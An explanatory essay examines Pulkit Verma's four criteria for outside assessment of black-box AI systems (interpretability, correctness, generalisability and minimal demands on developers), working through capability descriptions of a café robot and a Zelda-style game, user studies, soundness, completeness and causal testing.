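# Four criteria for external AI assessment: interpretability, correctness, generalisability and minimal demands on developers

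## The problem of outside assessment and the source of the four criteria

Third-party assessment of an AI system is an examination by a party outside the organisation that built or deployed it. The assessor may be a government institute, a research group, a commercial firm, or a computer program that runs the tests automatically. In 2024 Pulkit Verma, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, named four requirements for a method of such assessment: people must be able to understand its results, the results must be accurate, the method must work on many kinds of system, and it must require little of developers, who may otherwise decline to take part. Verma worked mostly with robots and planning programs, and the precise definitions behind the four criteria come from that work.

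Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, illustrate the problem with an elderly couple whose household robot learns and adapts to their home. The couple want to know what the robot can do, what will happen if they give it a command, and under what conditions. They did not design the robot, and they may be unable to access its software or understand it. After a year of learning, the robot may also behave differently than it did when it was new.

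Users can find out what a human helper knows by asking. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a customer who asks a delivery person whether refrigerated food can be carried in an ordinary bag. A "yes" in summer is cause for concern. A delivery robot often cannot answer such a question, because its software may not record the conditions under which its actions succeed. The robot is a black-box system, which means that the customer can observe what it does but not how it works inside. It is also taskable, which means that users can give it new tasks after they receive it.

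### Verification and assessment

Engineers use verification to check that a program is safe. The inputs are the program (including its intended task), assumptions about the environment, and a safety property. The 2025 tutorial *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, by Srivastava and Verma, uses a car's controller as an example. One property forbids any state in which the car has reached its final location and its velocity is above zero. Another forbids a velocity below 0 or above 20. The engineer checks whether any execution of the program can enter a forbidden state. If none can, the property holds as long as the program stays the same and the assumptions about the environment are true.

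All of these inputs come from the designer, who cannot supply them for a taskable system. When a user tells a robot to clear the table, no designer has written a specification for that task. The code adapts after delivery in ways the designer cannot foresee. Nobody has written down the safety property either, since what counts as safe depends on whose kitchen it is.

Srivastava and Verma locate four points at which things can go wrong between a user's wish and its result. The user's words may fail to capture what the user wants. The system may derive an objective that differs from those words. The behaviour it computes may serve that objective badly. That behaviour may also have effects that the system did not predict. An engineer who verifies the program against its original specification examines only part of this chain. "The designer is out of the loop!" they write, and they argue that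 the user needs an assessment of the whole chain, specific to one user and one deployment, which the assessor repeats as the system changes.

That goes a little too far, because their own method needs a list of the system's instructions and usually a simulator to run it in. Both normally come from the developer, even though the developer no longer sets the standard of good behaviour. Assessment also covers less than verification, which covers every execution within its assumptions. An assessor watches a finite number of runs, so they have to infer the rest and show that the inference is sound. The two methods can be used together. For example, a developer can verify a speed limiter that never changes and leave the behaviour that does change to an assessor.

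### What the assessor gives the user

An assessment in Verma's sense produces a description of what the system can do. The running example in the 2023 paper is a café robot that moves plates, cans and other items between the counter and the tables. Its three capabilities are picking up an item, placing an item, and moving from one location to another. A capability is something that a system can bring about by its own planning or learned behaviour. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024), a summary of his doctoral project, distinguishes capabilities from actions, the primitive choices from which the system builds its behaviour. Turning a single joint of the arm would be an action, while picking up a soda can, which is how a café owner thinks of the task, is a capability.

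The robot's software represents the world in quantities such as the roll, pitch and yaw of an object. The owner describes the same world with a vocabulary of yes-or-no concepts, called predicates. This example has five: the robot is at a given location, its arm is empty, it has charge, a given item is at a given location, and the robot is holding a given item. Each predicate has a rule for determining from the underlying numbers whether it is true.

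A capability then has three parts: a name, a precondition and a set of effects. The precondition lists what must hold before the robot can use the capability. The effects are alternative outcomes, each with a probability, and exactly one of them comes about each time. Verma and his co-authors write all this in a formal language for planning problems that involve chance, but it goes into English without loss. The robot can pick up an item from a location if its arm is empty, it has charge, and both it and the item are at that location. When it tries:

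- with probability 0.7 it picks the item up, so that it is now holding the item, its arm is no longer empty and the item is no longer at the location;
- with probability 0.2 it loses its charge;
- with probability 0.1 nothing changes.

A café owner can use this description to work out how likely the robot is to clear five plates from a table. If an attempt to pick up a plate changes nothing, the precondition still holds and the robot can try again, but it can't if the attempt drains its charge. The robot therefore keeps trying until it either gets the plate or runs out of charge. If nobody recharges it, its probability of getting any one plate is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78 per cent. For all five plates the probability is (7/9)⁵, about 28 per cent, even if the robot never fails at moving or at putting a plate down. An owner who had watched one successful demonstration would be unlikely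 to guess a number that low. However, the description covers only what its five predicates can express. None of them concerns breakage, so a robot that chips every second plate could have exactly the same description.

To produce the description, the assessor gives the robot queries, each consisting of a starting situation and a set of instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is at a table with a soda can, a plate and a bowl, and the instructions are to pick up an item whenever the arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher and put it in. The robot carries out the instructions several times, in a simulator if mistakes would be dangerous, and the assessor records what happened at each step. The robot only has to act, so it needs no access to a model of its own behaviour.

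### The four criteria

Verma set out the criteria in his doctoral dissertation, *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2024). Its abstract proposes that an automated third party should assess black-box taskable systems, and lists four "main desiderata" for whatever carries out the assessment:

- interpretability: it generates a description of the system's functionality in a language that the target user can understand;
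- correctness: the description of how the system works is accurate;
- generalizability: the approach works well for different types of AI system;
- minimal requirements: it places no complex requirements on the AI system, since manufacturers otherwise "might not support such an assessment".

Interpretability and correctness are properties of the description, while generalisability and minimal requirements are properties of the method that produces it. The phrase "target user" makes interpretability relative to a person. In AIhub's *Interview with Pulkit Verma* (2024), Verma said that an explanation of an autonomous car for an automobile engineer would be very different from one for a middle-school student. He considered the ability to adjust the description automatically one of the most interesting parts of the work.

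Verma justifies minimal requirements differently from the other criteria. A user has an obvious interest in a description that is clear and true, and in a method that also works on next year's robot, but no direct interest in sparing the developer trouble. The case for this criterion depends on whether Verma's prediction about how companies will behave is right.

The abstract also reports that a simple query-response interface is enough to efficiently derive an accurate account of a system's capabilities, and that users find descriptions of capabilities easier to understand and reason with than descriptions of primitive actions. If both results hold up, an assessment can meet all four criteria together, at least for the systems Verma tested. The abstract calls these the "main" criteria, so there may be others, and other authors have drawn up different lists.

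### Where the criteria came from

Most of the list already appears in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (2021), a position paper by Siddharth Srivastava, with whom Verma worked at Arizona State. Srivastava wanted a way to judge AI systems, whatever their internal design, by how well they suit the people who have to work with them. He sorted systems into levels. A Level 0 system does well on ordinary performance measures such as speed and the quality of its behaviour. A Level I system must also be easy for its operators to use safely, which Srivastava would judge by how inclusive the set of operators is, how easily they can change the system's behaviour, which tasks the system can take on, and what form of safety guarantee it offers.

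The rest of the paper follows from a loophole in Level I. The standard is ease of safe use for whoever counts as an operator, so the maker of an unsafe system can blame any accident on an operator with too little training. A robot vacuum cleaner and an industrial robot can both reach Level I. The vacuum cleaner demands almost no skill of its owner and does limited damage when it tugs at a cable. The industrial robot can do far more harm, but people mostly cannot enter its work area while it is running, and only skilled engineers change what it does. Srivastava's Level II closes the loophole by requiring that a system make it easy for its operators to *learn* how to use it safely. An operator is now anyone qualified to start learning, and the cost of the training becomes a fifth dimension for judging the system. He expected most AI systems then in use to do poorly on it.

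Srivastava asked what "minimal external interface" a system must have before anyone can evaluate it independently. He suggested one that connects the system to a simulator and lets the assessor observe how it responds to high-level instructions. He considered this a natural requirement, since developers already test their systems in simulators and a taskable system has to accept instructions anyway. He also thought that the public would more readily adopt systems that were easier to assess.

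Interpretability appears in 2021 as ease of learning, generalisability as the insistence that assessment work with arbitrary internal designs, and minimal requirements under nearly their later name. Correctness is the least developed of the four, because Srivastava wanted assessment to be accurate but did not define accuracy. The later technical papers supplied the definitions.

*Asking the Right Questions*, which appeared at the same conference in 2021, turned the proposal into an algorithm. Verma and colleagues cited Srivastava for the need to determine the "minimal requirements for AI systems" that would ensure interpretability and support assessment. Their method requires the system to disclose its instruction set (the names of its actions and the kinds of object each applies to) and to run in a compatible simulator. The user supplies the vocabulary, which the system never needs to know.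 The assessor specifies a starting state and a sequence of instructions, and the system reports how many steps it completed and what state it ended in.

At this stage the demands on developers were linked to interpretability. The doctoral project outlined that year in *Data Efficient Algorithms and Interpretability Requirements for Personalized Assessment* (2021) was likewise meant to produce algorithms and "requirements of interpretability". By 2024 minimal requirements had become a separate criterion with its own justification. Throughout, the list was the work of one research group, which also used it to judge methods it had built itself. That does not make the criteria wrong, but it is a reason to test them on systems the group did not have in mind.

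### Audit, assurance and evaluation

People who examine AI from outside use several terms for their work, with different meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "evaluation" to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. It uses "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, which is a broader sense than the program-checking one above. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. Audits are normally understood to be independent. The security firm Trail of Bits objected to a definition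 of "audit" that omitted independence, and cited an international safety standard, IEC 61508, which uses the phrase "systematic and independent examination". Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives to those who rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. It places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Other authors use "assurance" for the examination itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for a framework that covers both the process of building and deploying a system and the outcomes the system produces. By these definitions, Verma's method is an evaluation of a system. An auditor could use its results, but would also have to examine the company.

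In late 2026, the outside assessors of the most capable general-purpose models include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a handful of small, mostly non-profit groups. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among these groups. In September, the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is still unsettled who will pay these evaluators and how much they may see. The question of how much they may see has been disputed since at least *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

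## What interpretability requires

Verma's first criterion requires the assessor's report to give a description that its target user can understand. Many AI researchers use "interpretability" to mean the study of what the weights and activations inside a neural network compute, but an assessor can meet Verma's criterion without examining them. In this respect, the criterion is compatible with *Beyond Explainability* (2025), which argues that regulators should rely on validation (checks that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust) because explaining the system may be technically or economically unfeasible. Verma's criterion also requires that the target user be able to understand the results of those checks.

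The criterion also differs from explaining a single decision. Attribution methods, for example, estimate how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on automating mobile networks, objects that such methods give no consistent view of the system as a whole. When a system acts over many steps, its users may also ask why it took one course of action instead of another. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) aims to answer such questions in the user's own vocabulary and makes the AI system responsible for doing so.

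Someone who has just bought a robot has not yet seen it make a decision they could ask about. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) point out in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* that most non-experts hesitate to ask questions about new AI tools, and often don't know which questions would reveal a system's limits. The researchers therefore want users to have a summary of what the system can do before it does anything. The assessor translates the system's behaviour into the user's terms, which Verma and Srivastava (2024), in *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*, count as an advantage of the method.

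### Vocabulary and abstraction

The 2021 paper uses a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, moves around a grid. He must defeat a monster called Ganon and fetch a key, in either order, and then leave through a door. A program plays the game with five keyboard keys. W, A, S and D turn and move Link, and E does everything else. Pressing W moves Link up one cell if he already faces up and nothing blocks the way. If he faces another direction, it only turns him to face up.

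A reader who knows all five keys still can't tell whether this program can defeat Ganon. That depends on how well the program plans, and two programs with the same keys can differ completely. A software update can also change what a program can do without changing its keys. Verma and his co-authors therefore describe capabilities instead of actions.

The vocabulary for this game has seven predicates: an object is at a location, a location has a wall, a location is clear, Link has the key, Link has escaped, Ganon is alive, and Link is next to Ganon, the key or the door. The rule behind each predicate is its evaluation function, which takes a detailed state of the simulator and returns true or false. The paper gives an example from a simulated world of toy blocks. Block *a* is on block *b* exactly when

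z(a) > z(b), x(a) = x(b) and y(a) = y(b),

where x and y give a block's horizontal position and z its height. Verma and colleagues concede that such definitions can be inaccurate. This one would count a block hanging a metre above another as being "on" it.

The assessor applies every evaluation function to a detailed state *s*, and the statements that come out true make up a described state, f(s). The function f, called the abstraction, usually maps many detailed states to one described state, and f⁻¹ maps a described state back to the set of all detailed states that share it. For example, none of the seven predicates records which way Link is facing, so four detailed states that differ only in whether he faces up, down, left or right have the same described state.

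That loss does no harm here. The E key defeats Ganon only when Link faces the monster, so a claim about the keystroke would hold in only one of the four states. But the program can turn Link first, so the claim that it can defeat Ganon holds in all four. The paper's formal guarantees assume that the program can get from any detailed state to every other detailed state with the same description. If a missing concept makes a difference that the program can't undo, the description may be inaccurate.

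### Discovering capabilities from behaviour

The group's earlier method required the system to disclose a list of its actions. Here the assessor has to find the system's capabilities itself. It gives the system random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal, and records every state the system passes through as an execution trace. The assessor then translates each state into the user's vocabulary and deletes consecutive repeats, so turning on the spot disappears from the trace. Each remaining change between states is a candidate capability.

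In one trace, Link stands in cell (6,3) and Ganon in the neighbouring cell (5,3). The described state includes the statements that Ganon is alive, at (5,3) and next to Link. In the next described state, all three are false and Link has not moved. The assessor records these differences as the effects of a candidate capability. Link then walks into the empty cell, which gives a separate candidate.

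The assessor then replaces the names with placeholders, so that the description covers any two neighbouring cells, and merges candidates that now match. The result is still incomplete, because a trace shows what was true when the program acted but not which of those facts it needed. For each predicate, the assessor must find out whether a capability requires it to be true, requires it to be false, or does not depend on it. To do this, the assessor gives the program pairs of states and checks whether it can get from one to the other. For example, the assessor starts a game in which Ganon is alive and sets the same state without Ganon as the goal. If the program succeeds, the assessor can discard any description in which Ganon must already be dead.

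A template for each predicate turns the finished description into English. The player can use capability C4 when the monster is not defeated, the player is in cell 1, the monster is in cell 2, and the player is in a cell adjacent to the monster. Afterwards cell 2 is empty, the monster is defeated and no longer in cell 2, and the player is not adjacent to it. A reader will recognise this as "defeat Ganon", but the algorithm only produces the label C4. The other five capabilities it found in this game are going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, picking up the key and opening the door.

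The vocabulary also determines what counts as a capability, so whoever chooses it decides how detailed the report will be. Suppose it had only three predicates: Ganon is alive, Link has the key, and Link has escaped. The report would then describe a winning game as three changes and leave out all the walking. If the vocabulary also had a predicate for the direction Link faces, the report would include a change every time he turned.

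### The user study

Verma and colleagues tested whether people find such descriptions easier to use than descriptions of keystrokes. They recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. After everyone had read the rules of the game, one group read English descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read English descriptions of the six capabilities. Participants picked the best short summary of each description from a list, and the rest of the survey used the summaries they had picked.

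Participants then saw pairs of pictures, a start and an end, and chose which of five options would take Link from one to the other. The options were sequences of keystrokes for one group and sequences of capabilities for the other. Five questions counted. A sixth contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. This left 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (The paper puts the number of discarded responses at 23, but these group sizes imply 24.)

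On average, the capability group answered all five questions faster, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). It also got more answers right, but the paper reports a significance test only for the times. The paper charts both results without stating the values.

When asked to choose summaries, all 43 people in the capability group picked the intended one for four of the six capabilities. For going next to the door, 91 per cent did, and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84 per cent did, and the other 16 per cent, about seven people, chose "break key". They took an accurate description of picking something up to mean destroying it, even though the game had only four rules.

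Keystrokes are a weak comparison because the keystroke group had to trace strings of a dozen or so letters across a grid, which takes time however well a person understands the keys. Nobody would normally give a user such a list to explain what a program can do, and a short manual or a video would have been a stronger comparison. The tasks were also brief, and the answers had no consequences. Participants never had to decide whether to let the system act, or to notice from a description that it could do something dangerous.

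### Judging safety from a description

An experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory comes closer to such a decision. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", a pun on signal temporal logic), asked 62 people to check formal specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. Each specification limited where the robot could go and when. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan that satisfied it would lose. They saw the specifications in three formats: raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees.

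Participants answered an average of 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could have expected to score 50 per cent. The format made no significant difference, and familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were mostly right about the valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

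Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers whose authors claimed that specifications of this kind were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu told MIT News that the claim might hold in some abstract sense but "not for anything close to practical system validation". Hurley, Paleja and colleagues later tried active learning as a remedy in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024).

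These results are compatible with Verma's. A capability description covers one step at a time, while a temporal specification constrains a whole course of events, which is harder to keep in mind. Verma and his co-authors also tested their descriptions on people, but their participants had to find one sequence that worked, while Siu's had to make sure that no permitted plan failed. This difference probably matters more than the notation. A café owner deciding whether to leave the robot alone with customers faces the second kind of task. Verma's user study is decent evidence that people can plan with a capability description, but almost no evidence that they can judge safety from one.

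Software could take over part of that work. Planning programs can process Verma's descriptions, so a program could search for a sequence of capabilities that ends in a state the owner wants to avoid. The owner would then have to understand only the question and the answer, but would also have to trust the program.

### Who the reader is, and who writes the vocabulary

An owner, a regulator and an engineer need different reports on the same robot. A regulator needs concepts that match the wording of a rule and stay the same across manufacturers, so that it can compare products. An engineer may want the joint angles that the owner's report leaves out. All three reports could be accurate and still share very few statements.

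Srivastava and Verma suggest three ways to obtain a vocabulary. People who work together, such as factory staff, often share one already. The assessor can train users in a fixed set of terms. There are also techniques for extracting a person's concepts and linking them to a system's data. The tutorial lists as an open question which formal representation suits which user.

A café owner can say "the robot is holding the plate" but can't write the evaluation function, the rule that detects this in the simulator's data. An assessor or the developer has to write it, and a developer has an interest in the result. For example, if the rule for "collision" requires contact above a certain force, a robot that keeps nudging customers with less force than that would have no recorded collisions. The report would be true by its own definitions, but it would mislead a reader who takes "collision" in the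 ordinary sense.

Readers can also misinterpret what a description leaves out. The description of C4 does not mention the key. In this formal language, any predicate that the effects omit keeps its value, so a reader may conclude that defeating the monster leaves the key where it was. The description doesn't mention noise either, but only because the vocabulary has no word for it. Readers who see only the English text cannot distinguish these two kinds of omission. The assessor can easily fix this by printing the full vocabulary, with the rule for each term, next to the description.

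The templates in the user study produce stiff sentences, which a language model could rewrite more smoothly. But Srivastava and Verma treat it as an open research question whether language models preserve the facts when they turn formal language into ordinary language. If they don't, the rewriting could introduce errors into results that the queries were meant to make accurate.

### Reports on language models

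Assessors often report on language models with benchmark scores, the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. These scores are easy to read but may still fail the interpretability criterion, because they may not show users how the model will perform on their own tasks. Suppose a model summarised 90 per cent of test contracts correctly, and that the failures were exactly the contracts over fifty pages long. A law firm that handles only contracts that long should expect every summary to be wrong, while a firm that handles only shorter ones should expect every summary to be right.

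Unlike the café robot's description, the score does not show when the capability works or list what else may happen. It also counts a summary that omits a minor clause the same as one that confuses the debtor with the creditor. Trail of Bits argued that audits should measure performance against verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks, in a comment that the NTIA, a US government agency, cites in its work on AI accountability. "This model summarises contracts of up to fifty pages without confusing the parties" would be such a claim, and the firm could act on it. Kim and colleagues go further and require an assessment to offer concrete recommendations for improvement and evidence that people can use the method.

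A vocabulary for describing language models is harder to write than one for a grid game. A program can count pages, but a person or another model has to judge whether a summary confuses the parties, and that judge will sometimes be wrong. It is also uncertain how far the symbolic descriptions used in planning research extend to language models. An assessor can still follow the structure of those descriptions without using the formal language, by stating the conditions, the possible outcomes, including the bad ones, and how often each occurred.

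### What assessor and developer have to provide

The assessor has to choose the reader before testing begins, because the report's vocabulary depends on the reader and affects which capabilities the tests can find. The report should include that vocabulary and its rules. The assessor also has to test the report on people like its intended readers. The right answer to some of the test questions should be "no, this is not safe", because Siu's participants did worst on those. A new study for every robot would cost too much, but an assessor could test one report format thoroughly and reuse it.

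Besides watching the system run, the assessor needs enough access to the simulator to read its detailed states and apply the evaluation functions to them. The assessor also needs to turn a described state back into a detailed one from which the system can start, and Srivastava and Verma list the means of doing so among the method's inputs. Verma and his co-authors consider simulator access a reasonable request, because developers keep control of their internal software. The demand is greater for a company whose simulator is itself a trade secret.

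## What correctness requires

Verma's second criterion requires an accurate description of the system. The description and the system can be compared only when both are expressed in the same terms. In the 2023 paper with the café robot, Verma and colleagues therefore translate the robot's real behaviour into the vocabulary's predicates and judge the assessor's description by how well it matches the translation.

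They compare the two transition by transition. A transition ⟨s, c, s′⟩ consists of a described state s, a capability c that the robot uses in that state, and the described state s′ that follows. For example, the robot is at the counter with an empty arm, a charged battery and a soda can in front of it. It uses its pick-up capability and ends up holding the can. A description allows this transition if it gives the outcome a probability above zero.

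### Soundness and completeness

A description is sound if the robot can make every transition the description allows. It is complete if it allows every transition the robot can make. The owner may count on something that can't happen if the description is unsound, or be surprised by something that does happen if it is incomplete.

Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a description that allows no transitions is sound, and one that allows any state to follow any other is complete. Even together, they don't depend on how likely each outcome is, so a description that gives a 1 per cent risk of a drained battery can be as sound and complete as one that gives the true risk of 20 per cent. Verma and colleagues call a probabilistic description correct only if it is sound and complete and gives every set of effects its true probability.

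Completeness covers only the capabilities on the assessor's list. In the 2023 method, the system supplies the names of these capabilities, so a complete description can still omit a capability that nobody named. The method for the Zelda game finds capabilities by itself. Verma and colleagues prove that it discovers, with probability 1, every capability expressible in the vocabulary, but only in the limit of infinitely many random traces and if each capability has some chance of appearing in them.

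### Variational distance

Soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing properties. To measure how far a description is from the truth, Verma and colleagues use the variational distance:

δ = (1/|D|) × Σ | true probability of s′ − described probability of s′ |

D is a set of test transitions the researchers generate from the real system, and the sum runs over all of them. Each probability is the chance of reaching s′ when the robot uses c in s.

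Suppose an assessor describes the café robot's pick-up capability with probabilities of 0.8 for success, 0.1 for losing charge and 0.1 for no change, when the true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In 100 test transitions, the robot will succeed about 70 times, lose its charge 20 times and do nothing 10 times. The description is off by 0.1 for each success and each loss of charge, and correct for the rest. The distance is the average error, (70 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 0.09.

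That small distance has a large effect on the owner's plans. The robot has about a 28 per cent chance of clearing five plates before its battery dies, but the owner would calculate (8/9)⁵, or about 55 per cent. Described values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would give almost the same distance, 0.08, but would lead the owner to calculate about 24 per cent, which is close to the truth. The variational distance doesn't reflect which errors matter to the user.

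The distance between the described and true probabilities can also miss an error completely. Suppose the description has the right probabilities but omits the charged battery from the preconditions. The robot can't pick anything up with a flat battery, so every pick-up in the test set starts with a charged one. The probabilities agree on all of them, so the distance is zero. The assessor would have to add failed attempts to the test set to catch the mistake.

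When Verma and colleagues compare their method with a rival, they use an approximate version of the distance under the same name. For each test transition, they draw one outcome from the description and count how often it differs from the real one. Even a perfect description of the café robot would score 0.46, because two independent draws from outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 differ 46 per cent of the time. Readers therefore need to know which version a reported distance refers to.

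### The two theorems

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about the descriptions their query algorithm produces. Both assume that the truth about the system can be written exactly in some vocabulary, which I'll call the true vocabulary.

The first theorem concerns the description before the algorithm fills in the probabilities. The description is sound if the assessor's vocabulary is contained in the true one, and also complete if the two vocabularies are equal.

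Under the second theorem, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of times the system repeats each query grows without limit. This requires equal vocabularies, a sound and complete description to start from, and identifiable effects for every capability.

Effects are identifiable if an observer can tell which of them occurred from at least one starting state. Suppose a robot that clears tables sometimes removes only the plate and sometimes both the plate and the cup. These outcomes look the same if the table started without a cup, but an observer can distinguish them if it started with both items. The effects are therefore identifiable, and the assessor should estimate their probabilities from starting states where the outcomes differ.

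The proofs rely on further conditions missing from the theorem statements. The assessor has to find a state in which each capability works, because otherwise there is nothing to vary. The first theorem also requires that effects be identifiable and that each occur at least once while the assessor is watching. The second also requires that the runs be independent and follow the same probabilities.

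In practice, the most important requirement is observing every effect. Verma and colleagues had the system repeat each query five times in their experiments, and they calculate that each capability appears in at least twice as many queries as there are predicates. With five predicates, this guarantees at least 50 runs of each capability. An outcome with a probability of 1 per cent has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never occurring in 50 independent runs, which would leave the description incomplete. The estimated probabilities are also uncertain after so few runs. A robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least 40 times out of 50, and the description would then put its success rate at 80 per cent or more. Neither theorem gives a margin of error for a finite number of runs.

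### A missing concept

Now suppose the café robot's vocabulary has no predicate for charge. The other four predicates are in the true vocabulary, so by the first theorem the description should be sound. It would list three preconditions for picking up an item: the arm is empty, the robot is at the location, and the item is there. It would also say that the robot picks up the item with probability 0.7 and that nothing changes with probability 0.3, because losing charge now looks the same as doing nothing.

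Everything on this list is true of the robot if its battery is charged. If the battery is flat, an owner can find that all three conditions hold and give the command, but the robot will do nothing. The list also misleads an owner who starts with a charged robot. It implies that a failed attempt has no effect on later ones, so the robot should be certain to clear all five plates eventually, but the true probability is 28 per cent. After one failure, there is only a one-in-three chance that the battery still has charge (0.1 / 0.3), so the next attempt has about a 23 per cent chance of success, not 70.

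This description is unsound under the definition in terms of transitions, because it allows the robot to pick up a can when the battery is flat, which the robot can't do. But Verma and colleagues then add a second reading for cases where the truth is written in the same planning language as the description. On that reading, a description is sound if every precondition and effect it lists is also in the truth, and complete if it lists every precondition and effect in the truth. The description that omits charge is sound on this reading, since its three preconditions are among the four true ones.

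The paper presents the reading by lists as a consequence of the definition, but the two disagree about preconditions. Every precondition rules out some transitions, so a description with too few preconditions allows too many transitions:

| Error in the description | Judged by transitions | Judged by lists |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a real precondition | Unsound | Incomplete |
| Adds a false precondition | Incomplete | Unsound |
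| Omits a possible outcome | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Adds an outcome that never occurs | Unsound | Unsound |

The proof of the first theorem works with lists of preconditions and effects, and shows that the algorithm adds each item only in its true form. For a partial vocabulary, the theorem therefore supports the claim that each listed item is true, but not the claim that the robot can do everything the description allows. The two claims no longer differ when the vocabularies are equal and the description has neither omissions nor additions.

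An owner needs a capability to work in the situation they are actually in. Translating the truth into the smaller vocabulary as well could defend the theorem, but the result is too weak for that owner. It merges the charged and flat states into one, and guarantees only that the robot can pick up the can from at least one of them. In the Zelda paper, Verma and colleagues measure soundness more strictly, by whether a capability is realizable, meaning that the system can carry it out from every detailed state that fits the precondition. A description that omits charge fails this test because the precondition also fits states where the battery is flat. Their theorem on realizability doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that the system can undo any difference the vocabulary misses, and a robot with a flat battery can't recharge itself.

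Two descriptions can also list different preconditions and still predict the same behaviour. "The arm is empty" and "the arm is empty and the robot is not holding the can" are different preconditions, but they are true in exactly the same real situations. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma and colleagues allow for this by proving that their algorithm returns a set of descriptions, each functionally equivalent to the system's own model. Defining soundness by transitions is more useful to a user than defining it by lists, and an assessor who reports that a description is sound should say which definition they mean.

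### Causes and coincidences

A description can fit everything a robot has done and still be wrong about why. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, give the example of a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A program that learns from the robot's delivery records might infer that the robot can deliver a crate only if the crate is blue. No record contradicts this, so the mistake is discovered only when someone gives the robot a crate of another colour.

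An assessor can do that deliberately. Changing one fact to see what difference it makes is called an intervention, and the definition of a cause that Verma and Srivastava take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern depends on it. A fact is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- the fact and the outcome both hold;
- changing the fact, while some other facts keep their actual values, would prevent the outcome;
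- no smaller part of the fact would meet the first two conditions.

The café robot's charge is a cause of its ability to pick up a can, because it can't pick one up without charge. Its blue paint fails the second condition. "Blue and charged", taken as one fact, fails the third, because the charge alone is enough.

The assessor intervenes in each query by choosing the starting state, which reveals preconditions, and the instructions, which reveal effects. Verma and Srivastava prove that the algorithm from *Asking the Right Questions* produces descriptions that are sound and complete with respect to causes, meaning that a description contains every causal relation that holds for the system and no others. The proof applies to systems whose actions always have the same result in the same state.

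Programs that only observe can add false conditions or miss real ones. If every place a delivery truck has started from was painted blue, they may add blue paint to the preconditions. Some programs delete any condition that never changes, but this fails if the robot can also repaint places. If every recorded trip stayed within one city, the records can't show whether the truck can drive to another, so a program may miss a condition that keeps trips within one city. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Verma and Srivastava call the false condition a failure of soundness and the missing one a failure of completeness, which matches the reading by lists but is the reverse of the reading by transitions.

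The false condition does no harm if the owner will only ever have blue crates. Causal accuracy matters when the robot will work in situations that differ from those in its records, which is the usual reason for commissioning an assessment.

Interventions don't solve the problem of the missing concept, however. An assessor who sets up a state using four predicates leaves the battery level to the simulator. If the simulator starts every run with a full battery, the assessor may see little sign that charge matters. Longer runs would still offer a clue, because once the battery is flat, every later attempt in the same run fails. Independent failures would be scattered at random, so an assessor who finds such clusters should suspect that the vocabulary lacks a concept.

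### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The 2023 paper assumes full observability, meaning nothing relevant about the state is hidden, and a static environment, meaning only the robot changes anything. A café with customers is not static. If a customer takes a plate just as the robot reaches for it, the assessor may record the plate's disappearance as an effect of the robot's capability.

The system also has to stay the same during the assessment, and the description is reliable only until the system changes. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) addresses systems that have drifted from their known behaviour. Its method updates an old description with far fewer queries than starting again would take, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers correctness only with respect to what the assessor has observed.

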